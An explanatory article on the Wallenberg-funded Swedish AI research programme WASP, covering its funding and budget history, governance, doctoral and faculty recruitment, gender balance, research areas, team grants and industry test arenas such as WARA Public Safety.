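# WASP and WASP-HS: the Wallenberg foundations' AI research programmes in Sweden

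## The foundation, its grants and the 2018 expansion into AI

The Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP) is a Swedish programme of research and doctoral training in artificial intelligence, machines that act without step-by-step human control, and the software that runs them. The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation (KAW), a private foundation, started it in 2015, and it is the largest single research programme in Sweden. WASP funds research projects, helps universities hire researchers from abroad, and runs test sites where academics work alongside companies. It puts its total funding at SEK 7.2 billion, a little over $700 million at about ten kronor to the dollar, and expects to continue until at least 2034.

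A second programme, WASP-HS, studies how AI affects people and society. Two sister foundations of KAW started it in 2019. It is separate from WASP and has its own host university and a much smaller budget.

### Where the money comes from

K. A. Wallenberg, chairman of Stockholms Enskilda Bank, and his wife Alice set up the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation (KAW) in 1917 with shares worth SEK 20 million, or about SEK 744 million in today's money. The foundation has since given away almost SEK 42 billion and now puts its assets at SEK 303 billion. In 2025 it awarded a little over SEK 2.5 billion, less than 1 per cent of its assets.

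Most of the money for those grants comes from company dividends. KAW is the largest of 16 non-profit foundations that carry the Wallenberg family's name or honour its members. Their main assets are Investor AB, a holding company on the Stockholm stock exchange, and Wallenberg Investments, which they own outright. According to the family's corporate website, the three largest foundations hold 23.3 per cent of Investor's capital but 50 per cent of its votes. Investor owns large stakes in other companies, including the bank SEB, which names Investor as its largest shareholder. The wider group of holdings includes the telecoms company Ericsson, the defence company Saab, the engineering company ABB and the drug maker AstraZeneca. The holding companies pass profits from these firms to the foundations, which grant them to Swedish universities. The 16 foundations gave a total of SEK 3.1 billion in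 2025.

KAW's purpose is to benefit Sweden by supporting basic research and education, mainly in medicine, technology and the natural sciences. It makes grants to individual researchers and projects, and also runs what it calls strategic programmes in fields it has chosen. WASP is the largest of these programmes. The others cover wood science, quantum technology, data-driven life science, sustainable materials and forests.

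### Who runs WASP

Linköping University hosts WASP. According to WASP's *Organization and governance*, a programme director answers to a board of directors, and management groups under the director handle different parts of the work, such as recruitment and the graduate school. An international scientific advisory board gives outside advice. Amy Loutfi, a professor of computer science at Örebro University, has been programme director since January 2025.

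WASP's *Board of Directors* has eleven members. Seven come from universities and four from companies: Ericsson, SEB, Saab and the security-intelligence firm Recorded Future.

Universities take part in WASP either as partners, which are full members with a seat on the board, or through affiliated groups, which are WASP research groups at non-partner universities. The programme began in 2015 with four partners, Chalmers, KTH, Linköping and Lund, and Umeå had become the fifth by the end of 2019. Örebro and Uppsala joined through affiliated groups in 2018, and Luleå did so in 2022. Uppsala became the sixth partner in February 2026, by which time the team under its WASP professor, Thomas Schön, had grown to more than 60 researchers (Uppsala University, 2026). Loutfi described the promotion as KAW's decision, so the donor seems to choose the partners. Uppsala is due a board seat, but the published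 list of board members does not yet include anyone from there.

Leaders of WASP have also held senior posts at the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation (KAW). Sara Mazur was vice-chair of WASP's first board, which WASP (2015) announced that June, and later chaired it; she then became KAW's executive director. Anders Ynnerman, a professor of visualisation at Linköping, ran WASP from July 2020 to the end of 2024 and then became chair of its board. The same month, he also took charge of all KAW's strategic programmes, according to the foundation's *Anders Ynnerman to Head the strategic programs* (2025). He becomes KAW's deputy executive director at the turn of the year 2026–27, according to the foundation's *New Leadership for the Wallenberg Foundations*. This arrangement provides continuity and keeps the foundation informed about its largest programme, but it also means that the chair of the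 programme spending the foundation's money holds a senior post at the foundation.

### From autonomous systems to AI

WASP began as the Wallenberg Autonomous Systems Program, and all its research came under that heading until 2018. The launch announcement, which the university network ECIU carried as *SEK 1.8 billion for research* (2015), listed self-driving cars, smart energy grids, more efficient transport systems, decision support, and ways for emergency teams to reach remote disaster areas. These all involved autonomy in the engineering sense, meaning vehicles, robots and large software systems that act on their own with people around them. Peter Wallenberg Jr., KAW's chair, spoke of a fourth industrial revolution, but the announcement did not mention machine learning. "Software" was soon added to the programme's name, and "AI" was added later.

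By the autumn of 2017, Google's AlphaGo program had beaten the world champion at Go, and neural networks were improving quickly because computing power had become cheaper. On 15 November, Linköping University (2017) announced that KAW was adding another SEK 1 billion to WASP for AI. KAW calls it a jubilee grant because the foundation turned 100 that year.

The money went to two branches, each led by a KTH professor. Danica Kragic, a robotics researcher, led the first, which covered machine learning, deep learning (machine learning with neural networks) and a next generation of AI called "explainable AI". Explainable AI is meant to let users ask a system how it reached an answer and get a justification. In arguing for the grant, Kragic said that the United States, Canada and Britain had already spent heavily, and that Sweden needed to compete by attracting researchers from abroad and keeping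 the ones it educated.

Johan Håstad, a theoretical computer scientist, led the second branch, on the mathematics of AI. Engineering methods had produced the big advances in driving, face recognition and decision-making, but he held that further progress would require understanding the mathematics underneath. The foundation could have left this branch out if it had only wanted to catch up with the Americans. Linköping University described the machine-learning branch as the larger one, but each branch got resources for 14 senior researchers and 40 doctoral students.

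A further SEK 70 million went to computing equipment. The target for the whole programme rose to at least 250 doctoral students, at least 75 of them company employees, from at least 100 in the launch announcement, half of them in industry. The university also mentioned 46 senior recruitments, compared with 28 in the two AI branches. The higher figure probably covers the whole programme, since WASP's report on its first ten years gives the original recruitment target as 16.

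In 2018 the programme took its present name and organised its research into AI, autonomous systems and software. It divided AI further into a machine-learning part and a mathematical part, and split the graduate school into an AI track and an autonomous-systems track. Within a few years WASP merged the two tracks into one curriculum because the techniques had converged. Research on autonomous systems now often combines older control methods with machine learning.

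Ynnerman and Loutfi credit the founders with a "sensitive antenna" for what would become important, and note that the programme was in place well before ChatGPT. This is half right, because the 2015 plan picked a field close to AI rather than AI itself. KAW's quick correction is better evidence of its judgement. It came thirty months after the launch and five years before the general public took an interest in AI.

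### The budget, step by step

KAW has repeatedly enlarged WASP, each time well before the existing money ran out. In December 2019, when the existing funding had seven years left, WASP announced an extension of nearly SEK 1.3 billion in new money. WASP (2022) then reported another SEK 725 million, partly for cybersecurity. The next total appears in the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *WASP*, an undated profile of the programme. In the table, co-funding is the part that universities and companies pay. Except in the first row, it is the total minus KAW's share.

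| Step | Total (SEK bn) | From KAW | Co-funding | Runs to | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2025 | ECIU; end date from WASP |
| November 2017 | 3.0 | not stated | not stated | 2026 | Linköping University |
| December 2019 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 2029 | WASP |
| May 2022 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2031 | WASP |
| 2024 | 6.5 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 2031 | Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation |
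| 2026 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 1.0 | at least 2034 | WASP |

The step to SEK 6.5 billion happened before 2025, although it is often dated to that year because WASP's ten-year report used the figure that spring. WASP (2024) still gave 6.2 billion in an April report, and the government's AI Commission was using 6.5 billion by November. Between those dates, WASP (2024) announced SEK 70 million from KAW to spread AI methods to other sciences, and mentioned SEK 125 million for an upgrade of Berzelius, the AI supercomputer at Linköping that KAW paid for. Together these come to SEK 195 million, almost exactly the rise in KAW's share. The two sums probably explain that rise, though neither WASP nor KAW has said so explicitly.

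The latest increase added about SEK 1.1 billion of KAW's money, roughly as much as the grant that brought AI into the programme, but there seems to have been no press release about it. The 2026 headlines on the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *Press* pages don't mention it, and neither do the foundation's older releases, back to May 2025. The closest item, from 20 February 2026, concerns a plan within WASP for a large Swedish language model, with no sum in the headline or summary. KAW's profile of WASP still had the old total after Uppsala joined in February, while WASP's site has the new total next to a recruitment count from May. The increase therefore most likely became public in the spring of 2026.

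In the table, KAW's announced grants up to December 2019 total about SEK 3.6 billion (1.3 billion, about 1 billion and nearly 1.3 billion), but at that point WASP put KAW's contribution at 4.2 billion. The SEK 600 million difference is too large to be rounding. A further grant in 2018 or 2019 would explain it, and so would a change in what WASP counts as its own budget, but neither is on record. The end dates also contain a smaller discrepancy. In 2022 WASP said that it was extending the programme "by one year" to 2031, but the last announced end date was 2029, so it must already have been moved to 2030.

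The latest change in co-funding is also puzzling. It fell from about 1.4 billion to about 1.0 billion even though the programme was extended. Rounding could explain about a hundred million of the drop, but not four hundred million. KAW may have taken over costs that universities or companies had agreed to cover, or WASP may now leave out contributions that it used to count. WASP has given no reason. The planned share from universities and industry has fallen throughout, from 28 per cent of the budget in 2015 to 24 per cent in 2019, about 21 or 22 per cent from 2022 and 14 per cent under the present plan.

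WASP's whole budget averages SEK 360 million a year over the twenty years from 2015 to 2034, of which KAW pays about 310 million. KAW's contribution equals an eighth of what it gave away in 2025, a large share for one programme. Its other commitments have been growing too. KAW gave away SEK 2,195 million in 2023, according to its *The Foundation 2023*, and its programme in data-driven life science now has a budget of SEK 3.55 billion, half the size of WASP's.

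### The AI Commission and public money

No good like-for-like figure exists for what the Swedish state spends on AI research. The closest comparison is what a government committee thought it should spend. The government appointed the committee, led by the industrialist Carl-Henric Svanberg, in December 2023. The committee, which its members named the AI Commission (2024), delivered its roadmap for Sweden in November 2024, more than seven months early. The roadmap is SOU 2025:12 in the official series of government reports.

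The Commission judged Sweden's overall position harshly. The country had dropped from 17th to 25th place in a year in Tortoise Media's Global AI Index, and ranked 57th for government strategy. The Commission judged research much more favourably, calling the starting point "relatively good" and naming WASP as the most significant part of an ongoing rise in AI skills. It also pointed out that Swedish AI researchers had their supercomputer, Berzelius, through KAW. Even with the foundation's support, it asked for large national investments in both the short and the long term, with research taking the biggest share of its proposed spending.

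The Commission wanted the state to spend SEK 655 million a year for ten years. Of the total of 6.55 billion, 3 billion would go to a few centres of excellence and 2.4 billion to graduate schools that would train 600 people to doctoral level. The rest would pay for 200 postdoctoral posts, 50 visiting professors and 500 posts that researchers would split between a university and another employer. The total was about equal to WASP's entire budget at the time, and the target for doctorates was the same. The main difference was that the Swedish Research Council, a state agency, would distribute the money through competition between universities, with no core group of partners.

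The Commission's praise for WASP came partly from inside the programme, though it may well be deserved. Mazur sat on the Commission, as did Fredrik Heintz, a Linköping professor whom WASP's *Program Director* page lists as a co-director.

Mazur then also signed the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's formal reply to the government's consultation on the report, *Remissvar över betänkandet AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2025). She, Peter Wallenberg Jr., Ynnerman and Loutfi supported the roadmap's direction and said Sweden urgently needed a national AI strategy. They also urged caution about new initiatives, writing that the state should expand what already works and add something new only to fill an identified gap. Örebro University, Loutfi's employer, was more direct, proposing to scale up WASP instead of creating parallel structures.

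A fair argument for this advice is that Sweden has few people who can supervise AI research, a shortage the Commission itself acknowledged, and several new graduate schools would compete for them. Still, the advice comes from organisations that would gain from it, and it would route public money through a programme whose direction a private donor sets. In its later *Action plan for Sweden's AI Strategy*, the government said that its measures, most of which it adopted in 2025, address major parts of the Commission's proposals.

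### One donor's weight

The most direct worry these figures raise is that one foundation can steer a country's research. WASP's ten-year report is good evidence that it can. In it, WASP says that it has "significantly changed Swedish mathematics" and shifted the subject's focus, so that AI is now at the centre of research in the participating departments. WASP presents this as an achievement, but a mathematician in a field with no bearing on AI might see it differently, since no public body decided that the subject should move.

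The reply is that KAW adds to public funding rather than replacing it, and that the donor chooses only the field. Within the field, WASP selects research projects in open competition. The foundation can also point out that the state was slow, since the Commission's main complaint in 2024, seven years after the AI grant, was a lack of political leadership. These arguments are reasonable, but they do not fully answer the point about mathematics, because departments would have shifted towards the funded field however fairly WASP ran its competitions.

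Co-funding makes the problem worse because a university that joins has to commit resources it could have used for something else, so the donor's priorities also shape part of the university's own budget. The size of this burden depends on how universities and companies divide the co-funding, but the budget announcements give only the combined figure. The universities seem willing to accept it. Uppsala welcomed full membership after eight years as an affiliate, and the vice-chancellor of Linköping, Jan-Ingvar Jönsson, calls the programme a very successful initiative. The fall in the co-funding share since 2015 should also have eased the burden.

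Three of the four firms on WASP's board, Ericsson, Saab and SEB, are among the Wallenbergs' most important holdings, so companies whose dividends help to pay for the research also have a say in how it is run. They also need people with AI skills. *Nvidia and Wallenberg businesses starting AI venture in Sweden* (Daly, 2025) reported that Ericsson, Saab, SEB, AstraZeneca and the family's investment company were joining the chip maker Nvidia to build a supercomputer for business use, and that Saab would use AI to speed up its defence work. The venture is separate from WASP, but its owners are obvious employers for WASP's graduates.

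At the launch in 2015, Peter Wallenberg Jr. said the programme should do basic research, with a marked transfer of skills to industry, and was not there to drive industrial product development. Around 80 companies and organisations now work with WASP, far more than the number in which the family has large holdings, and academics have a clear majority on the board. Wallenberg companies still benefit, as was planned from the start. The foundation argues that what helps these companies also helps Sweden. That is often true of firms that employ so many of the country's engineers, but the foundation, rather than an elected government, decides when it is.

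## Doctoral students and faculty recruited through WASP

Doctoral students do most of the research in WASP. The programme's main targets are 600 new PhDs, 150 of them in industry, and at least 80 new faculty members. A doctorate in Sweden takes four years of full-time study, but most students spread it over five because they usually spend a fifth of their time teaching. WASP's graduate school is national, but every student also belongs to a university department, follows that department's course rules and receives the degree from the university.

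### Academic, industrial and affiliated students

An academic student works at a university, where a supervisor must first win funding for the project. WASP ran a call for such funding between November 2025 and January 2026, for up to 15 projects. Supervisors described the research in at most four pages, and WASP assessed scientific quality, novelty, the supervisor's record and relevance to the programme. The winners then had until 13 November 2026 to propose a student, and WASP cancels any project without an acceptable candidate by that date. WASP excluded supervisors who had won similar grants in 2024 or 2025, which should spread the positions across more research groups. Other academic students are recruited through larger grants, such as the packages for newly recruited faculty.

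Under its standard terms, WASP pays an academic student's salary and payroll charges for four years, up to SEK 50,000 a year for travel and materials, and 15 per cent of a full-time salary for supervision (WASP 2024).

An industrial student is a company employee who studies for a doctorate at a university. The company applies together with a senior researcher, and a student cannot apply alone, according to WASP's *FAQ*. The application names the candidate, so WASP judges the candidate's grades along with the project. WASP (2025) offered up to 15 such projects in its 2025 call. Students must spend at least a fifth of their time at the company and at least a fifth at the university, although WASP (2025) warned companies at a webinar that a fifth at the university is too little in practice.

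WASP pays the company SEK 600,000 for each year of full-time study and the university group up to SEK 250,000 a year, or as much as SEK 3.4 million per student over four years. At these rates, 150 industrial doctorates would cost about SEK 510 million, or 7 per cent of WASP's budget. The company pays the rest of the student's costs. It also has to be patient, because about a year and a half of the four goes to courses, some of which may not interest the company. At the webinar, Mikael Norrlöf, who supervises industrial students at ABB Robotics, advised companies not to expect products as output. The presentation also included the question of how a company can be sure that the new PhD will stay, but no definite answer.

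One of ABB's students, Bernhard Wullt, is close to the kind of candidate WASP looks for. After a master's degree in mechanical engineering, he spent four years at ABB working on mechanical design, predictive maintenance and software. In 2021 he began a doctorate at Uppsala on motion planning for robot arms.

According to WASP, the seven companies with the most industrial students are Ericsson, Saab, Zenseact (which makes software for self-driving cars), the truck maker Scania, AstraZeneca, ABB, and the two Volvo companies, which WASP counts as one. Ericsson, Saab, AstraZeneca and ABB are Wallenberg holdings, so the donor's own companies are among the heaviest users of this subsidy. They also employ many engineers, so they would probably rank high on any such list. Most of the roughly 80 companies in the scheme have only one student, and they include firms far from traditional engineering,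 such as the mobile-games company King. Public organisations and research institutes cannot take part.

Affiliated students join the graduate school with funding from elsewhere. In the autumn of 2025, WASP offered up to 15 of these places to students who had completed no more than a year of their doctorate. Affiliated students can take the same courses as WASP-funded students and apply for the same stays abroad, but their university or company pays their salary and travel. This lets WASP widen its network at little cost.

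### What the graduate school adds

Every student must take 27 credits of WASP courses, a little under half a year of full-time work. Swedish doctoral students normally take about 90 credits of courses in all, so WASP students take most of theirs outside the programme. WASP requires a short ethics course and two of four foundational courses: autonomous systems, AI and machine learning, mathematics for machine learning, and software engineering with cloud computing. Only one of the AI and mathematics courses counts towards this minimum, so everyone must study something beyond machine learning. Students choose the remaining 12 credits from the foundational courses and a list of advanced ones, such as reinforcement learning, learning theory and topological data analysis.

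One advanced option is a project course. WASP's *Courses* describes groups of five to seven students with different skills working on a practical problem with an outside partner connected to Swedish industry. Other courses bring together students from all the member universities, often in person. A small department could hardly offer this range alone.

Students also spend much time together outside class. First-year students attend a week-long summer school in August, and there are thematic ones for later years, according to WASP's *Graduate School*. All students attend a winter conference. During the first two years, WASP takes students on two trips abroad to visit universities and companies. In 2023 the destinations were Québec and Toronto, Boston and Pittsburgh, and Zürich. From 2026, students must have passed at least one course that counts towards the 27 credits before they can join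 the second trip, according to WASP's *Study trip Spain*.

A student can also apply for money to spend up to six months with a research group abroad. WASP graduates can apply for funding for a postdoc at a foreign university, and then for a grant to return to Sweden. Between 2020 and the spring of 2025, 28 graduates won postdoc scholarships from WASP and KAW, and two came back on return grants. One of the two, Rebekka Wohlrab, joined WASP with the first group of students and took her doctorate at Chalmers. She then went to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and returned to Chalmers as an assistant professor.

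Swedish doctoral students outside WASP can also attend conferences, take courses elsewhere and look for a host abroad, but they have to arrange and finance each of these separately. WASP provides them together, along with several hundred contacts in the same field. The Swedish Research Council's *Graduate schools contribute to stronger research environments* (2026) supports the general idea, describing how cooperation between universities widens the choice of courses and strengthens supervision, and how graduate schools need outside money for this. It also identifies the burden of co-funding and the poor continuity of time-limited grants as drawbacks. Co-funding is a burden in WASP too, but the programme has largely avoided poor continuity because KAW has kept extending it.

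The graduate school trains specialists, while WASP-ED helps universities bring AI into courses for other students, such as future doctors, economists and teachers. Nordin (2022) reported in *WASP-ED to Make Swedish Universities at the Forefront of AI Education* that WASP-ED began in January 2022 with SEK 18.6 million from another Wallenberg foundation.

### Progress towards 600 doctorates

By April 2025, WASP had admitted more than 740 doctoral students, and more than 180 had graduated. By June 2026, 280 had defended their theses and 488 were still studying, according to the newest count, in *Summer letter from WASP Program Director* (Loutfi, 2026). The table compares these figures with earlier ones, including WASP's own for 2021.

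| Date | PhDs so far | Active students | Faculty recruited | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 43 | 364 | 46 | WASP |
| December 2023 | 112 | over 400 | 65 | WASP |
| April–May 2025 | over 180 | about 500 | 75 | WASP; WASP |
| May–June 2026 | 280 | 488 | 83 | Loutfi; WASP |

In April 2025, WASP was still 420 doctorates short of its goal of 600. At about 50 a year, it would have needed more than eight years, until 2033, to reach the goal. The programme was then due to end in 2031, but its end date is now 2034. The rate of 50 a year was a reasonable assumption at the time, since Ynnerman (2024) wrote in *Reflecting on five years as WASP Program Director* that WASP was producing an average of one PhD a week.

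The pace has since picked up. WASP's dated list of theses has 39 entries for 2023, 50 for 2024 and 77 for 2025. At the 2025 rate, the remaining 320 doctorates would take a little over four years, until the second half of 2030. If the rate fell to 50 a year, WASP would reach the goal in late 2032.

WASP looks likely to reach its goal of 600, because the 320 students it still needs are about two-thirds of those now enrolled. Few seem to drop out. Of the students admitted by the spring of 2025, some 50 to 70, less than a tenth, have neither graduated nor remained active. The eventual losses will be higher, because recent entrants have had little time to leave, but WASP would need new students only if more than a third of the present ones gave up.

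The target of 150 industrial PhDs is harder to reach. WASP had produced only 33 by May 2025, or 18 per cent of its graduates, while the target implies 25 per cent. A little over 100 industrial students were active then, so WASP would need more to reach 150 even if all of them finished. Their number has hardly changed since 2021, when there were 104, while the graduate school as a whole has grown by a third. If each student takes five years, 100 students should yield about 20 doctorates a year. At that rate WASP would reach the target in about 2031, which is within the programme's lifetime but leaves less room for delay. The yearly numbers vary, though. In 2023, WASP listed a company beside 12 of the 39 new PhDs.

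### Where graduates work

In April 2026 WASP published a follow-up of 236 graduates. According to the list of theses, about 250 people had defended by then, so the follow-up covered nearly all of them. It found that 62 per cent worked in industry and 35 per cent in academia, and that 72 per cent lived in Sweden. Of the graduates in Sweden, 74 per cent worked in industry.

Going by these percentages, roughly 66 graduates were abroad, about 40 in universities and only about 20 in companies. Many of the academics are presumably postdocs, whom WASP encourages to go abroad and hopes will return. At least for now, the loss to foreign employers is therefore smaller than the 28 per cent living abroad would suggest.

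The count does not measure how much of this WASP caused. Engineers with doctorates often go into industry, and many of these graduates might have earned the same degree and taken the same job without the programme. Industrial students already had a company job when they started, so a good part of the 62 per cent results from how WASP selects people. The figure for staying in Sweden is also hard to attribute to WASP, because someone with an employer and perhaps a family in the country has other reasons to stay.

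Individual cases suggest that WASP made a difference for some people. Frank Jiang, who founded a company that makes data-streaming software for vehicles and robots, credits WASP with keeping him in Sweden. Lars Svensson and David Gillsjö, both WASP graduates, built Nordic Forestry Automation on their research, and Svensson doubts that the company would exist otherwise. But WASP chose these examples for its own publications.

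A better test would compare WASP's graduates with similar people outside it. One natural comparison group is the candidates named in unsuccessful applications to the industrial calls. WASP could find out how many of them took a doctorate anyway and where they work now. Students in the same departments with other funding would be a second group, although WASP may have picked the stronger projects.

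### Recruiting faculty

WASP funds professors, but the universities hire them. It runs open calls, sometimes for a profile that its management has chosen and sometimes for fields that the universities want to strengthen. The standard package covers four years' salary, one or two doctoral students for four years each, and two postdocs for two years each. This lets a new recruit start a research group immediately instead of spending the first years applying for grants. Jens Sjölund, who joined Uppsala in 2021, used the package this way and says that the group's early research became the basis for later grants.

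The programme looks for people with experience abroad and aims to bring researchers into Sweden rather than move them between Swedish universities. It had made 75 recruitments by April 2025, and WASP put the total at 83 in May 2026, passing its goal of 80 more than five years before its 2031 deadline. WASP describes all 83 as international recruitments of senior faculty, but not all of them fit that description. Of the 13 people who joined in 2023, 11 were assistant professors, an early-career post. One of them, Olov Andersson, had completed a doctorate at Linköping within WASP and a WASP-funded postdoc in Zürich before KTH hired him. Bringing back a good researcher is a sensible use of the money, but it adds less to Sweden's pool of talent than hiring someone with no earlier tie to the country.

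WASP has not published a full breakdown of its recruits by university. Its 2021 and 2023 reviews name 24, less than a third of the total. KTH hired seven of them, Chalmers five, Linköping, Lund and Umeå three each, Örebro two and Uppsala one. Lund University reported around the end of 2019 that WASP was paying for 35 academic and 16 industrial doctoral students there, along with seven postdocs, four faculty members, and existing professors' time equal to seven full posts.

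Some recruits have built companies as well as research groups. Gustav Eje Henter came to KTH on a WASP assistant professorship and turned his research on synthetic human movement into Motorica, a company that generates character motion for computer games. Volker Krueger, a professor recruited through WASP, runs the Copenhagen company RiACT with WASP doctoral students. Its software lets people program industrial robots by dragging and dropping blocks on a screen. Its main obstacle in 2025 was sales, because small manufacturers were reluctant to try an unfamiliar method.

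WASP does not seem to have published how many recruits stay after their four-year packages end, which matters more in the long run than how many arrive. It could publish a figure, since it had made 46 appointments by the end of 2021 and most of those packages must have ended by now. The available evidence is scattered. Umeå University still listed both of its 2021 recruits, Alexandre Bartel and Alp Yurtsever, in January 2024, but their packages had not yet ended.

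Winning other grants is an indirect sign that the groups can survive. WASP counts 94 significant grants from other programmes to its recruits, other faculty and managers between 2016 and 2024, but some came from KAW, so not all of them show independence from the donor. *A year of growth, collaboration and excellence* (Loutfi, 2025) gives a stronger sign, reporting that WASP researchers won nearly a tenth of the starting and continuing funds that the Swedish Research Council announced that year. Universities also pay some of the cost. Helena Lindgren, a professor at Umeå, mentions matching funds that helped the department with its larger wage bill.

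### Gender balance

Women are a minority in WASP's fields, and they made up only 7 of its first 41 faculty recruits (17 per cent). WASP set up a Diversity and Inclusion Group in 2021, and from 2022 to 2025 women made up 9 of 34 recruits (26 per cent). WASP calls this a significant improvement, but at the earlier rate about six of the 34 would have been women, so the increase amounts to three people and could easily be due to chance.

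WASP aims for at least 40 per cent of its doctoral students to be women, a goal it describes as "brave". Its ten-year report does not give the current share, so outside readers cannot tell from it how far the programme is from the goal. Part of WASP's reasoning is that current doctoral students will later be the applicants for faculty posts. It also argues that women on the faculty tend to recruit more women, though it cites no study for this.

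WASP has taken concrete steps to recruit more women. In 2021 it opened a funding call for female researchers in AI and held a workshop on recruiting them. The head of the diversity group now sits on the programme's executive committee, and women have priority for affiliated places. The strongest incentive is in the industrial call, where a company and its university partner may apply for two students instead of one if at least one of the students is a woman. WASP accepts or rejects both students together.

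One objection to the pair rule is that it ties one candidate's chances to another's sex. Two men with an excellent joint project cannot apply as a pair, while a man in a mixed pair gets a place that would not otherwise have been available. In the rule's defence, WASP still assesses the candidates' grades and the project's quality, and the rule gives companies a reason to look for women they might have overlooked.

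The pair rule also has a limited effect on the overall share of women, because each mixed pair includes a man. If women made up a quarter of the students recruited individually, mixed pairs would have to supply 60 per cent of all students for the overall share to reach 40 per cent. The 2025 call had at most 15 industrial projects, and the academic call that followed allowed only one student per project, so the pair rule cannot bring WASP to 40 per cent by itself.

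## What WASP's technical research covers, and where AI safety fits

WASP sorts its research into machine learning, the mathematics of AI, autonomous systems and software. These areas overlap because researchers in all four now use machine learning.

### The four research areas

In machine learning, Simon Olsson at Chalmers studies whether a trained model can replace a slow computer simulation. Scientists often simulate things that move partly at random, and the computer has to calculate the motion in small steps. A surrogate model learns from such simulations and then produces similar results with much less computation. Other machine learning groups apply AI to robots and industrial processes and try to make it efficient and dependable.

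WASP's mathematicians study which tasks a neural network can handle reliably, and why. Networks often work well even though no one can predict where they will fail. WASP's researchers use statistics, topology (the study of shape) and optimisation theory to explain this behaviour. They also adapt models to a single field, which can make them smaller and more reliable.

In autonomous systems, Lars Svensson, who later co-founded the forestry company, worked on how a self-driving car or truck should plan its path and steer in a critical situation. The wider question is how to combine older control methods, which often come with mathematical guarantees, with machine learning, which copes better with camera images and other messy data.

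Software researchers study how a company can approve a system for use when part of it learned its behaviour from data. A tester cannot trace a neural network's fault to a line of code and correct it, as with ordinary software. Robert Feldt, who chairs WASP's management group for software, thinks gradual improvements to existing methods will not be enough and that "in a sense there is a revolution needed". The area also covers AI tools for programmers, and WASP counts automatic program repair and testing among its main contributions.

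### Large team grants

For problems that need several disciplines, WASP has a grant called NEST, short for Novelty, Excellence, Synergy and Teams. Ynnerman started it in 2021.

WASP (2026) opened its latest general call in January. Three to five investigators apply together, and their leader must be able to spend at least a quarter of full-time work on the project. They can request up to SEK 4 million a year for five years. International experts judge the applications, the best teams attend a hearing, and the experts then recommend projects to WASP's board, which decides. The criteria are scientific quality, novelty, the team's record, the mix of disciplines, and relevance to Swedish industry or society. Company participation is optional but helps an application.

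A grant does not cover the full cost of a project. WASP caps its payment for overheads at 25 per cent, including 5 per cent for premises, so a university that wins a NEST grant may have to add its own money.

The first call, in 2021, drew 35 applications from more than 100 researchers, and nine won grants, according to WASP's *NEST Environments*. Their subjects included computing systems for data-heavy work, security for internet-connected devices, and robots for space and the deep sea. A call in 2023 led to five projects on cybersecurity. KAW set aside SEK 200 million for research and recruitment in that field, according to WASP's *Five research projects will increase Sweden's resilience against cyber attacks* (2024). Each project could receive up to SEK 20 million, so the five account for at most half of that sum.

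WASP then ran joint calls with two of KAW's other programmes, DDLS (data-driven life science) and WISE (sustainable materials). The newest general round, NEST Futures, gave seven projects a total of SEK 140 million, Techkoll reported on 2 December 2026 (*WASP satsar 140 miljoner kronor på sju forskningsprojekt*). The projects start in January 2027 or later.

| Round | Applications | Funded | Grants (SEK m) |
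|---|---|---|---|
| First call, 2021 | 35 | 9 | up to 180 |
| Cybersecurity, 2023 | not stated | 5 | up to 100 |
| With DDLS, 2024 call | not stated | 3 | up to 90 |
| With WISE, April 2025 | 28 | 5 | 100 |
| With WISE, November 2026 | 43 | 4 | 95 |
| NEST Futures, December 2026 | not stated | 7 | 140 |

WASP pays about half of the WISE grants. If the 2021 and 2023 projects received the maximum, WASP has committed about SEK 520 million to NESTs, plus its share of the life-science grants. The SEK 520 million is about 7 per cent of WASP's present budget of SEK 7.2 billion, so NESTs, though prominent, receive a small part of the money.

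The grants have become harder to win, at least in materials science. In the first joint call with WISE, WASP funded 5 of 28 applications, or 18 per cent. In the second, applications rose by half while the money stayed about the same, and 9 per cent succeeded, according to figures in *WASP-WISE NEST 2* (Sahlstrand, 2026).

These joint projects are the clearest examples of what WASP calls AI for science, the use of AI methods in other research fields. One of the new projects will use AI to look for carbon-based catalysts that use light to break down PFAS, a group of long-lasting pollutants. Another combines new sensor materials with automatic detection of hydrogen leaks, and a third uses AI to design and manage batteries. The 2025 round included work on recycled aluminium and solid electrolytes. In September 2026, the Wallenberg foundations also gave eleven research groups access to AI expertise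 for work on subjects including quantum processors, conducting polymers and drug development, according to Evertiq's *Wallenbergstiftelserna ger AI-stöd till elva forskargrupper* (2026).

### Research arenas

WASP's research arenas (WARAs) give university researchers access to equipment and data that companies own, since these researchers rarely have a robot factory or a fleet of boats to experiment with. WASP now lists six arenas. At WARA Robotics, researchers can test ideas in a virtual copy of ABB's laboratory in Västerås before travelling to the real one. WARA Operational Data publishes live measurements from an Ericsson data centre, which academics otherwise find very hard to get. The other four cover medicine, media and language, public safety, and large-scale AI computing.

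An arena needs a company as its main leader, at least two more industry partners and researchers from at least three universities. WASP's *WARA 3.0* (2026) requires industry to contribute resources in kind, such as staff time or equipment, worth half of the total budget. Although WASP is a programme for academic research, a single company group can receive up to 75 per cent of what it spends on an arena, while the limit for a university is 30 per cent. Most of the staff money has to go to engineers and others who run the shared equipment, which is a reason to pay the company that owns it.

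In 2025, the four arenas then running involved an estimated 91 doctoral students, fewer than one in five of the about 500 in the graduate school.

### WARA Public Safety and its links to defence

WARA Public Safety, one of the two oldest arenas, tests how drones, boats, ground vehicles and people can work together in an emergency. Its main site is Gränsö, outside Västervik on the Baltic coast. WASP's *AI guided drones conducted rescue operation* describes an early demonstration there in which small drones searched an area of sea together, found people in the water and sent an unmanned boat to help them. The vehicles moved and made decisions without human control.

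A shared software platform called the Core System makes this possible. *WARA-PS*, a 2021 paper on the arena, describes an architecture with a command-and-control system and a framework that plans and carries out tasks for boats and aircraft. A research group can connect its own drone or algorithm to the platform without first building the rest of the system.

By the data collection week in May 2026, the exercises had grown to 107 people from 39 organisations operating more than 30 vehicles. Six teams also entered a drone competition backed by Vinnova, the state innovation agency. One drone had to watch an area from high up and identify moving objects, while another followed the most important object and kept reporting its position. The organisers changed the priorities during the exercise, and the drones had to adapt in real time, according to WASP's *WARA Public Safety introduces Vinnova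 Drone Challenge at Data Collection Week*.

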